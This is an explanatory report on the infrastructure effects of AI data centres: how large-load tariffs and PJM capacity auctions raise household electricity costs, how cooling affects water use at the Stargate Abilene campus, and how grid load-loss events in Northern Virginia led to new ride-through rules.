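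Then the utility has to find enough generating capacity. I&M contracted for 840 MW from the Lawrenceburg Generating Station, a gas-fired plant in southern Indiana, and assigned 697 MW to its Indiana customers and the rest to those in Michigan, according to an order by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2024). The contract helps I&M meet its obligations, but Lawrenceburg was already running, so it adds nothing to the region's supply and leaves less for other buyers. Under Google's contract for a data centre in Fort Wayne, which came before the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) in April, Google transfers some of its own capacity to I&M and reduces its demand when the grid is short of power.

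The final step is a long contract. Without one, a utility could spend billions of dollars on a customer that arrives late, uses half the power it asked for or leaves after five years, and the other customers would have to cover the cost. Many utilities now write these contract terms into a large-load tariff that applies to every customer above a certain size.

I&M asked Indiana's regulators for such a tariff in July 2024. According to a public notice in the News-Banner, a local newspaper, it wanted a 20-year contract and a minimum monthly bill based on 90% of the capacity a customer had reserved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft then negotiated a settlement with the utility, the state's consumer advocate and the Citizens Action Coalition, a watchdog group. *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*, in The Indiana Lawyer, reports that the terms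 apply to customers that reserve at least 70 MW at one site or 150 MW in total. These customers must provide collateral and sign up for at least 12 years, plus up to five years at the start while their demand grows. The settlement based the minimum bill on 80% of reserved capacity instead of 90%.

The regulators approved the settlement in February 2025 with one change to the terms for customers that want to reduce their reserved capacity by more than 20%, Power Technology reported. Michigan later adopted similar terms for customers above 100 MW, with 15-year contracts and the same 80% minimum, according to the National Law Review.

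Under an 80% minimum, a company that reserves 1,000 MW and uses only 300 pays the demand charge on 800. This gives it a strong reason not to reserve more than it needs. But the protection is temporary, because a customer could leave I&M after 12 to 17 years, while transmission lines and power plants commonly last 30 years or longer.

### How PJM's capacity auction sets a price

A large-load tariff covers a utility's own costs, but it does not govern prices in PJM's capacity market. Capacity is a commitment to be available when the grid is most likely to run short, and PJM pays for it separately from the electricity a plant produces. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 100 MW commitment earns the plant's owner $32,500 a day, whether or not the plant runs.

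PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, though recent auctions have taken place about two years ahead. Power plant owners and customers willing to cut their demand offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has the capacity it needs, and pays the same price for every offer it accepts. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can raise the price of all the capacity in the region.

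The table below uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity above forecast peak demand, as a share of that demand.

| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Total at that price | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
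| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Data centres probably explain only part of the first jump, because PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants that year. The last three prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed with the region's governors.

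In its latest auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity. Even counting capacity that some utilities arranged outside the auction, the region was 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which is set at the level that should keep shortages to one event in ten years. PJM (2026) said the shortfall meant smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. High prices have so far brought in little new supply. New plants and upgrades to old ones provided only 525 MW of the total. The next auction, due in December 2026, is the last of the four under the price cap.

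### From the auction to a household bill

A household's share of these costs depends on how much electricity it uses when demand across the region is highest. Take a home that needs 2.5 kW of capacity, which is 0.0025 MW:

- at the 2024/25 price, 0.0025 MW × $28.92 × 365 days = $26 a year, or $2.20 a month
- at the 2028/29 price, 0.0025 MW × $325 × 365 days = $297 a year, or $24.70 a month

The increase is about $22.50 a month if the household's supplier buys all its capacity at auction and passes on the full price. Many suppliers own plants or have long contracts, as I&M does with Lawrenceburg, so their customers pay less of the increase. Capacity is also only part of the bill. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, up from 6.5% the year before, while the electricity itself made up 60%, according to Utility Dive (2026). Households also pay for local lines and other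 retail costs.

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for an estimated $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, the estimate was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

These sums are larger than the extra cost to everyone else, because data centres pay capacity charges too. For the home in the example, an auction that cost 38% less would have saved $9.40 a month if the whole difference came from a lower price. The saving would have been smaller, because some of the difference would have come from PJM buying less capacity, which doesn't reduce the bill of a household whose own needs are unchanged.

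### Whether households subsidise data centres

Data centre companies and some economists argue that large customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new customer that uses it heavily day and night takes on a share of costs that others would otherwise pay.

The argument works as long as the new customer doesn't cost too much to serve. A hypothetical utility with $800 million a year in fixed costs and a peak demand of 4,000 MW has an average fixed cost of $200 per kilowatt. If a data centre adds 1,000 MW and the utility needs another $100 million a year to serve it, the average falls to $180. If the utility needs another $300 million, the average rises to $220. If the data centre then closes while the utility is still paying that $300 million a year, the remaining customers face $275.

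Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in average electricity prices. Growth may have helped limit those increases, but cheap power also attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth. Most of that period also came before PJM ran short of capacity. Michigan's regulators mentioned the possible benefits of large, steady demand when they approved their tariff, but they still added rules to stop other customers from subsidising data centres.

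Consumer advocates point to current prices in PJM. The environmental group NRDC said in *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* that the July result would keep bills high until May 2029. The market monitor's figures support the view that data centres have raised capacity prices, and Bowring says the centres have also raised energy and transmission costs.

High prices should eventually lead companies to build more plants, which would bring prices down. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) found that investors were holding back because they could not tell how much data centre demand would appear, and because PJM kept considering major changes to the market. PJM (2025) also counted more than 46,000 MW of approved but unbuilt projects, many of them held up by permits, supply chains or rising costs.

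On this evidence, data centres are currently raising bills in PJM. A well-designed tariff can protect a particular utility's customers from the cost of a new substation, and the Citizens Action Coalition praised I&M's settlement for its protections. But the tariff cannot stop a data centre in Indiana from raising the capacity price that a household in New Jersey pays.

Households can also end up paying for data centres that do not exist. PJM bases its purchases on forecasts, and utilities in the region cut their large-load forecasts after the July auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the shortfall of about 6,800 MW could shrink to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM had already set the price for 2028/29 using the older forecasts.

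### The companies' pledge and the federal rules

On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Bowring thinks they cannot do this under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. A company that pays its own bill in full can still raise the price for other customers. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own generation or, if they cannot, to buy capacity through a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

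PJM has proposed something closer to this, a one-time purchase of the missing capacity, charged to the large loads behind the shortage. The plan needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets and interstate transmission. In late September FERC approved only part of it because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM filed a revised version a month later and now hopes to start on 1 March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*).

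The US Department of Energy also intervened in October, urging PJM to track whether each large project opens on time, shrinks or is dropped, so that the right customers pay for new generation. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, called the filing rare.

FERC has less power over the connection of data centres than over the wholesale market, because states regulate sales to final customers. Another PJM plan would have let large loads connect sooner if they accepted cuts in supply during shortages or brought new generation with them. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, finding that cutting off loads without matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

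On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large loads or change them. The orders cover faster studies, the allocation of transmission costs, data centres that share a site with a power plant, and new services for customers that can reduce their demand. The orders do not change any tariff themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order to PJM did not settle who pays for upgrades to the shared network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

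PJM answered on 16 November with a plan to study new power plants and new large loads together, in one year instead of two. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) explains that developers would have to commit money earlier, to discourage speculative projects. The plan would also identify the transmission costs that data centres cause, so that each state could decide whether to bill the data centres for them.

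Some large electricity customers oppose the plan. Miller (2026), writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that combining everything in one enormous queue would slow down power plants and their customers. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

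## Stargate Abilene: cooling and water

Stargate Abilene, the campus in west Texas where Oracle runs accelerators for OpenAI, uses closed loops of water and thousands of fans to move heat from the chips outdoors. Its developer expects the cooling system to use about as much water each year as four American homes. A researcher in Houston estimated that a campus of this size could use billions of gallons. The two figures assume different cooling systems, and the one that uses less water needs more electricity.

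### The campus and its expansion

Crusoe, a data centre developer, built the site's eight buildings on a campus that belongs to another developer, Lancium. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each building has 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW. The buildings hold Nvidia B200 and B300 chips. The estimated capital cost of the campus is $31.2 billion.

Builders began clearing the land around May 2024. The first building was running by late September 2025, the second by December and the next two by about May 2026. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW. It gave no date for the last two, which account for the remaining quarter of the 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates that they started running around 1 November, because an earlier building took about seven months from a similar stage of construction.

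In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 147 MW of facility power per building, which means the site needed seven buildings to pass 1 GW and did so about four months later than forecast.

The campus takes most of its electricity from the Texas grid and has a 350 MW gas plant, which Oracle describes as backup. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand next door. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that they had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the site. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware. But Microsoft took over the expansion later that month, so Bloomberg was right that OpenAI and Oracle would not be using it.

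Microsoft's part will have two buildings with 672 MW of IT power between them, so each would have more than three times the IT power of one of the existing eight. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* gives late 2027 as the planned opening. Epoch AI expects the buildings to use Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, with a capacity of about 1.48 million H100e. Fortune (2026) reported that all ten buildings would need 2.1 GW and that Crusoe would build a 900 MW gas plant for Microsoft's two. The plant's capacity is about equal to the power the expansion adds. Epoch AI lists the expansion's cooling system as unknown, so the water figures for the first eight buildings may not apply to it.

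### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate with narrow channels sits on top of each accelerator. Coolant flows through this cold plate, absorbs heat from the chip and leaves the rack through a hose. It then enters a heat exchanger, where thin metal walls separate it from water in a second circuit. Heat passes through the walls into the water, which carries it out of the building, and the coolant returns to the chips. Keeping the circuits separate prevents dirt in the large pipes from reaching the narrow channels on the chips.

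Outside, the operator can get rid of the heat in several ways. The simplest is a dry cooler, in which fans blow outdoor air over pipes of warm water, as in a car's radiator. An air-cooled chiller uses a compressor to move heat from the water into a refrigerant, which becomes much hotter than the outdoor air. Fans then cool the refrigerant's coils. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through moving air and part of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Large sites often use chillers that release their heat into a cooling tower's water instead of directly into the air.

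Satellite images of Abilene show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identifies as air-cooled chillers. This agrees with *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) by Crusoe, the site's developer. Water circulates continuously through the cooling pipes, and none of it evaporates to remove heat.

Air alone can cool ordinary servers. COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the limit for air cooling at about 20 to 30 kW per rack. A water-cooled radiator in the rack's rear door can handle more, but begins to fall short above about 70 kW. A GB200 rack, at more than 100 kW, needs liquid cooling at the chips, though fans still cool the memory and other parts that a cold plate doesn't touch.

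The warmer the cooling water can be, the less often a site needs its chillers. A dry cooler can cool water only when the water is warmer than the outdoor air. If the servers need water at 20°C, a dry cooler would heat it on a 38°C afternoon in Abilene, so the chillers have to run. If the servers can accept water at 45°C, a dry cooler with enough surface area can supply it that same afternoon without chillers. Cold plates make warmer water practical because they remove heat well enough to keep the chip within its temperature limits even when the coolant is warm. COMPASS reports that several data centres have used liquid cooling in this way to avoid building cooling towers.

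In hot, dry weather, a cooling tower can use evaporation to cool water well below the air temperature. At 38°C and 25% relative humidity, the theoretical limit is about 22°C. The tower can therefore supply cool water with much less refrigeration, but it continuously consumes water.

### How much water flows and how much evaporates

A cooling system can circulate a great deal of water and consume very little. The flow depends on how much heat each kilogram of water picks up on its way through the building. It takes about 4,186 joules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, and one megawatt is a million joules a second. If the water warms by 10°C:

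- 1,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = about 24 kg of water a second for each megawatt
- 24 kg × 824 MW = about 20,000 kg, or 20 cubic metres, a second for the whole campus

The same calculation shows why dense racks need liquid cooling. Cooling a 100 kW rack with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of 2.4 litres a second, which fits through a hose. With air that warms by the same amount, fans would have to push more than 8 cubic metres a second through a cabinet with a footprint of half a square metre. COMPASS projects that racks will approach 1 MW by 2028, and a 1 MW rack would need 24 litres of water a second.

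Evaporation removes far more heat per kilogram, about 2.45 million joules at ordinary outdoor temperatures. A megawatt-hour is 3,600 million joules, so the water consumed by cooling wholly through evaporation is:

- 3,600 ÷ 2.45 = 1,470 kg, or about 1.5 cubic metres, for each megawatt-hour of heat
- 824 MW × 24 hours × 1.47 = about 29,000 cubic metres a day for the whole campus

That is 7.7 million US gallons a day, the amount 28,000 American households use. Abilene has roughly 130,000 people, so a campus with cooling towers could have needed as much water as a large part of the city's homes.

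This figure assumes that all the computers run at full power. A real tower also loses some heat by warming the air, which reduces evaporation. But evaporation leaves salts behind, so the operator must regularly drain some of the salty water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. Pumps, transformers and other equipment also give off heat, which adds to the total.

### What the Abilene site uses

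Crusoe says that each building needed about a million gallons to fill its loop and will need about 50,000 gallons a year for maintenance. Filling all eight takes about 8 million gallons (30,000 cubic metres), which cooling towers at a site of this size would evaporate in a day. They would evaporate the campus's yearly maintenance water, 400,000 gallons, in about 75 minutes.

The only reported consumption figure for the whole site comes from Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, who told Texas lawmakers in spring 2026 that it had used 20 gallons a minute in the previous month, out of 500 that the city had offered. Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water* reports that three buildings were running at the time. Twenty gallons a minute is 10.5 million gallons a year, 26 times what Crusoe expects for maintenance. But more than 8,500 people were working there,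 which makes it 3.4 gallons a day per worker. Toilets, kitchens and construction could account for nearly all of it.

These figures come from the companies, and an independent meter reading would be better, but the city's offer makes them more credible. The full 500 gallons a minute would supply less than a tenth of the water the finished campus could evaporate, so its developers could not have planned to cool it mainly with cooling towers on that supply.

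For comparison, the cooling towers at Google's Omaha building, which have a capacity of 210.5 MW, would consume about 7,400 cubic metres of water a day if they ran at full capacity and removed all the heat by evaporation. According to Epoch AI, the building's permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 208 million gallons a day, but nearly all of this water is recirculated, and at most about 1% of the flow would evaporate.

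| Case | Water per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, maintenance of the cooling loops | 4 m³ | Crusoe's forecast for eight buildings |
| Abilene, whole site in spring 2026 | 109 m³ | McNamara's statement |
| Abilene, supply offered by the city | 2,700 m³ | McNamara's statement |
| One Google building in Omaha | up to 7,400 m³ | Calculation for full evaporation |
| Abilene if it used only evaporation | up to 29,000 m³ | Calculation for full evaporation |

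The highest estimates of Abilene's water use assumed equipment that the campus doesn't have. *Thirsty Data*, a 2025 presentation by Gamarra for the Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), estimated that the campus would use 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year with water-cooled chillers, or 0.6 to 1.3 billion with a mix of water and air cooling. The higher range equals 51,000 to 79,000 cubic metres a day. Even if all 1.2 GW of the facility's power became heat and was removed by evaporation, the towers would evaporate only about 42,000 cubic metres a day, so the estimate must also include a lot of blowdown. The higher range is a reasonable warning about what another developer might build, but it greatly overstates water use at Abilene.

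Closed loops have become common among the largest builders. Oracle (2026) says it uses them at all its large AI campuses, including one in New Mexico, where it will fill the loops with 2.5 million gallons of well water unfit for drinking. Google has promised air-cooled closed loops for its new data centres, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Another approach is to cool with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. xAI announced plans for a plant in Memphis that would treat city wastewater for this purpose. The plant would not reduce the amount of water consumed, because treated wastewater also evaporates during cooling. It would leave more well water for households, but less treated water would flow back into the river. Abilene's design avoids most of this consumption, which matters more in a dry region, where cities and farms may already have uses for their wastewater.

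### Electricity in exchange for water

Air-cooled chillers use less water than cooling towers but more electricity. COMPASS gives a PUE of about 1.15 for data centres that use cold plates with cooling towers and 1.35 for those that use cold plates with heat pumps, a category that includes air-cooled chillers. For 824 MW of IT power, the difference is about 165 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene is higher, at 1.43, but it is for the peak on a hot day.

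If a site has a fixed grid connection, every megawatt used for chillers is unavailable for computing. With cooling towers, 165 MW of facility power would support another 143 MW of computing. At $10 million a year per megawatt, the low end of Cleanview's revenue estimate, that would bring in $1.4 billion a year. The equipment for a closed loop may also cost more. Crusoe says developers rarely build closed loops this large because they cost more to own and maintain. A developer with plenty of cheap water and a small grid connection therefore has a strong reason to choose towers.

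Power stations consume water too, mostly to cool the steam that drives their turbines. As The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out, a data centre that draws more electricity therefore consumes more water elsewhere. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) reported an analysis by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which found that gas plants in Texas consumed 56 billion gallons in 2024, coal plants 34 billion and nuclear plants 26 billion, or about 116 billion in total. Texas generates roughly 550 TWh a year, so the average is about 210 gallons, or 0.8 cubic metres, per megawatt-hour.

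With that average, it is possible to compare the two designs for a site of Abilene's size at full load:

| | Cooling towers | Air-cooled chillers |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Facility power | 948 MW | 1,112 MW |
| Water consumed on site per day | up to 29,000 m³ | almost none |
| Water consumed at power stations per day | 18,000 m³ | 21,000 m³ |
| Total per day | up to 47,000 m³ | 21,000 m³ |

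Generating the chillers' extra electricity uses about 3,000 cubic metres of water a day at power stations, while air cooling saves up to 29,000 on site. Air cooling therefore saves water overall in Texas, even if the cooling tower it replaces would use only half the maximum. The site may still be responsible for thousands of times more water use than Crusoe's maintenance figure.

The state average may be too high for Abilene, because wind turbines and solar panels consume almost no water to generate electricity. Crusoe says the campus draws mainly on the region's renewable power, much of which would otherwise be wasted when the wind is strong. But the data centre also runs on calm nights, when gas, coal and nuclear plants supply more of the grid. Generating its electricity therefore consumes between almost no water and the 21,000 cubic metres in the table, depending on which plants increase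 their output to supply the campus. Those plants may also be far from Abilene, and draw their water from areas less prone to drought.

### Estimates for Texas and the United States

Estimates of data centre water use in Texas have fallen considerably. Gamarra's slides gave 49 billion gallons for 2025, with 34 billion used for cooling at data centres and 15 billion at power stations. The Austin Chronicle reported a HARC forecast from the same period of up to 399 billion gallons in 2030, or 6.6% of the state's water use. According to WaterWorld's *Texas data center expansion poses emerging risks to water resources, report finds*, a HARC white paper published in January 2026 estimated current use at 25 billion gallons a year, including power stations, and use in 2030 at 29 to 161 billion, or at most 2.7% of the state's total.

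The lower estimate for today looks right. Gamarra gives the demand of Texas data centres as 9,567 MW in September 2025, which would be about 84 million MWh over a year. Using 34 billion gallons would then mean about 405 gallons per megawatt-hour, the amount needed to remove all the heat by evaporation, and many Texas data centres don't work that way. The same slides cite a national average of about 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, which would give 8 billion gallons. The Sierra Club also found 8 billion for direct use in 2024. Adding 210 gallons per megawatt-hour for power stations brings the total to about 26 billion, close to HARC's revised figure and to the 25 billion that COMPASS gives for 2025. These estimates may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

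By this calculation, power stations account for about two-thirds of the water used to run Texas data centres. A ban on evaporative cooling would therefore not affect most of that water use, but more wind and solar power would reduce it.

COMPASS puts its 25 billion gallons at 0.4% of the water used in Texas. Nationally, data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, while farms used around 36.5 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Data centres now use about 5% of American electricity, or some 220 TWh a year. At 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, their direct water use would be about 21 billion gallons a year, less than a thousandth of what farms use.

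Data centres can cause serious local water problems even if their share of national water use is small, because a city cannot easily bring in water from another part of the country. In spring 2026, 85% of Texas was in drought, and the coastal city of Corpus Christi, which has a large petrochemical industry, had nearly emptied its reservoirs. A data centre that evaporated 29,000 cubic metres a day would be a major burden there. Cooling towers also use the most water in hot weather, when other demand is high.

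Data centres could also come to use a larger share of the state's water as they grow. UT Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* puts them at 3% to 9% of Texas's water use by 2040. The top of that range assumes a very large expansion. By spring 2026 companies had asked for 410 GW of large power connections in Texas, but Stacey Doré, an executive at the power company Vistra, told lawmakers that far fewer data centres than that would be built in the whole country. Even the low end is several times today's share. Gamarra says that neither the current state water plan nor the next one includes the growth of data centres.

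Better forecasts would require data that Texas doesn't have. In 2026, the state's utility commission sent out a survey on water and energy use, and fewer than a third of the 341 data centres answered (Hunt, 2026, *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*). Officials later told a state Senate hearing that they had no complete list of addresses and didn't know whether the operators that hadn't answered had received their letters (Inside Climate News, *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*).

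Haynes Strader, an executive at the developer Skybox, told lawmakers that only about 20% of the large data centres operating in Texas use evaporative cooling. Strader was describing 800 MW of capacity, less than a tenth of the demand in Gamarra's slides. The claim may be accurate for new AI campuses but omit most older sites, where evaporative cooling is more common.

Governor Greg Abbott has recommended a law requiring data centres to use the most efficient recirculating systems. Abilene's figures suggest that such a law would protect city water supplies well. It would also increase the load on the Texas grid, especially on the hottest afternoons, when chillers work hardest and households are running their air conditioners.

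## The Northern Virginia load loss of 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a short circuit on a single transmission line led data centres in Northern Virginia to switch about 1,500 MW of demand from the public grid to their own backup power. The grid kept working, but its operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once. In 2026 the same region had a loss more than twice as large. AI training can also disturb a grid without a fault, because thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together.

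### Six dips in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. According to its *Incident Review*, the disturbance began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The resulting short circuit, or fault, lowered the voltage in the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnected the line.

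Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so breakers automatically reconnect the line after a moment. This time the arrestor had failed permanently, and each attempt to reconnect the line caused another voltage dip.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | The arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | Second attempt at one end |
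| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | Second attempt at the other end |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | Third attempt at one end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | Third attempt at the other end |

The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the dips, which lasted about a third of a second in total. The breakers worked as intended every time.

Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over instantly. Most battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff there usually have to return the load to the grid by hand.

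Some of the data centres also had controls that counted dips. After three within a minute, these controls moved the load to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back. NERC (2025) nicknamed this design "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

### Why supply and demand have to match

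A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must produce what customers are using at each moment. The generators in large plants spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second, in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from the rotors, which slow down. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines put more energy into the rotors than the generators send out, and the rotors speed up.

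Take a hypothetical grid that produces 100,000 MW and whose rotors hold four seconds' worth of that output as kinetic energy, or 400,000 megajoules. If it loses 1,500 MW of demand:

- the rotors gain 1,500 megajoules a second, or 0.375% of their energy
- their speed rises by half that percentage, about 0.19% a second, because energy depends on the square of speed
- the frequency rises by 0.19% of 60 Hz, or about 0.11 Hz a second, until power plants reduce their output

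In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small because the state belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronised grid several times larger than the one in the example. The same loss of load would have raised the frequency more in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid.

High frequency can be as dangerous as low frequency. Steam turbines can suffer damaging vibrations outside a narrow range of speeds, so protection equipment disconnects them if they leave that range. If several plants disconnect at once, the grid goes from too much power to too little. Operators have well-practised responses to a loss of generation. They keep spare capacity ready and, as a last resort, automatic relays cut off some customers. After a loss of demand, they need power plants to reduce output quickly, but some plants cannot go much lower without shutting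 down.

A sudden loss of demand also raises the local voltage. Current flowing to customers normally lowers the voltage along the lines, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it again. When the current drops, the capacitors push the voltage too high. In 2024 the voltage reached 7% above normal, or about 246 kilovolts on a 230-kilovolt line, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

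### Why operators had not planned for it

NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level. It was more concerned that the loss had surprised the operators. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not for losing this much demand after an ordinary fault. Controls inside the data centres, rather than utility equipment, disconnected all 1,500 MW, and planners could not predict that without knowing the controls' settings.

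Many sites responded alike to the voltage dip because, as POWER Magazine explains, data centre companies copied designs from one campus to the next. Planners might have expected more variety from so many separate customers. Each owner had good reason to choose sensitive settings because switching to a battery costs almost nothing, while losing power to the computers can be very expensive.

Similar events continued in 2025. POWER Magazine cites a NERC count of two data centre load losses above 1,000 MW that year and many above 100 MW. On 17 February, Virginia again lost about 1,500 MW of load.

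The largest load loss came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, data centres dropped 2,970 MW, and the resulting high voltage led others to drop a further 1,099 MW. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows.

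In August PJM said the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. By November, when it was asking for new rules, it called such events serious threats. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the grid recovered quickly but one group of data centres had caused another to disconnect. If the first group were larger, its disconnection could raise the voltage further and cause more sites to disconnect.

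### Rules for staying connected

The main remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires a customer to stay connected during brief disturbances. Texas approved one on 9 July 2026 and put it into force on 1 August. The full text is in *Board Priority* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid and has recorded many losses of computing load since October 2022.

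| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a data centre must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

These limits would cover all six dips in Virginia, the longest of which lasted 0.066 seconds. A data centre may reduce its demand during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its level before the dip within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The rule also bans data centres from disconnecting based only on a count of dips. If a site's equipment needs such a count, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which is just enough to cover the Virginia sequence.

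A data centre that fails to comply has 90 days to investigate, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can disconnect it sooner if it poses an imminent risk. Companies told regulators that compliance could cost billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large electricity users, argued that ERCOT had no authority over retail customers and should issue only guidance.

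The rule generally exempts data centres that were operating by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed connection agreements and met other conditions by then. Stargate Abilene's first building was running that September, so the campus may be exempt. A site can lose its exemption if it makes a large enough modification.

In November 2026 PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through rules for computing loads of at least 50 MW. The rules would apply from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these loads and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. Including existing sites is important in Virginia because a rule for new sites only would leave the data centres that disconnected in July 2024 as sensitive to grid disturbances as before.

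MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed separate requirements for computing loads. It would define them as customers above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of IT demand, according to Howland's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (2026).

National rules are less advanced. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, in which it told grid companies to model data centres separately, test them before they start operating and install equipment to record their behaviour during faults. The alert carried no penalties and did not apply to the data centres, which NERC did not yet regulate.

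FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the July 2026 event, gave NERC until 31 December to submit binding standards. The first three cover connection studies, operating data and communications, and protection settings and monitoring. They passed their final ballot in October, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). PJM does not expect national ride-through requirements until 2027.

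### Why training makes demand swing

PJM has also deferred rules on how fast a data centre may change its demand in normal operation. The GPUs in a training run draw close to full power while they calculate in step, and much less while they exchange results.

*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training, reports that an H100's power draw can fall by 80% almost instantly. If this happened at once to every chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, demand would fall by 56 MW, more than a third of the cluster's 148 MW of IT power. Real swings are often smaller because operators try to overlap calculation with communication.

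*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, examines power readings from a large training run on H100s. In those readings, the power swings were strongest at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three a second.

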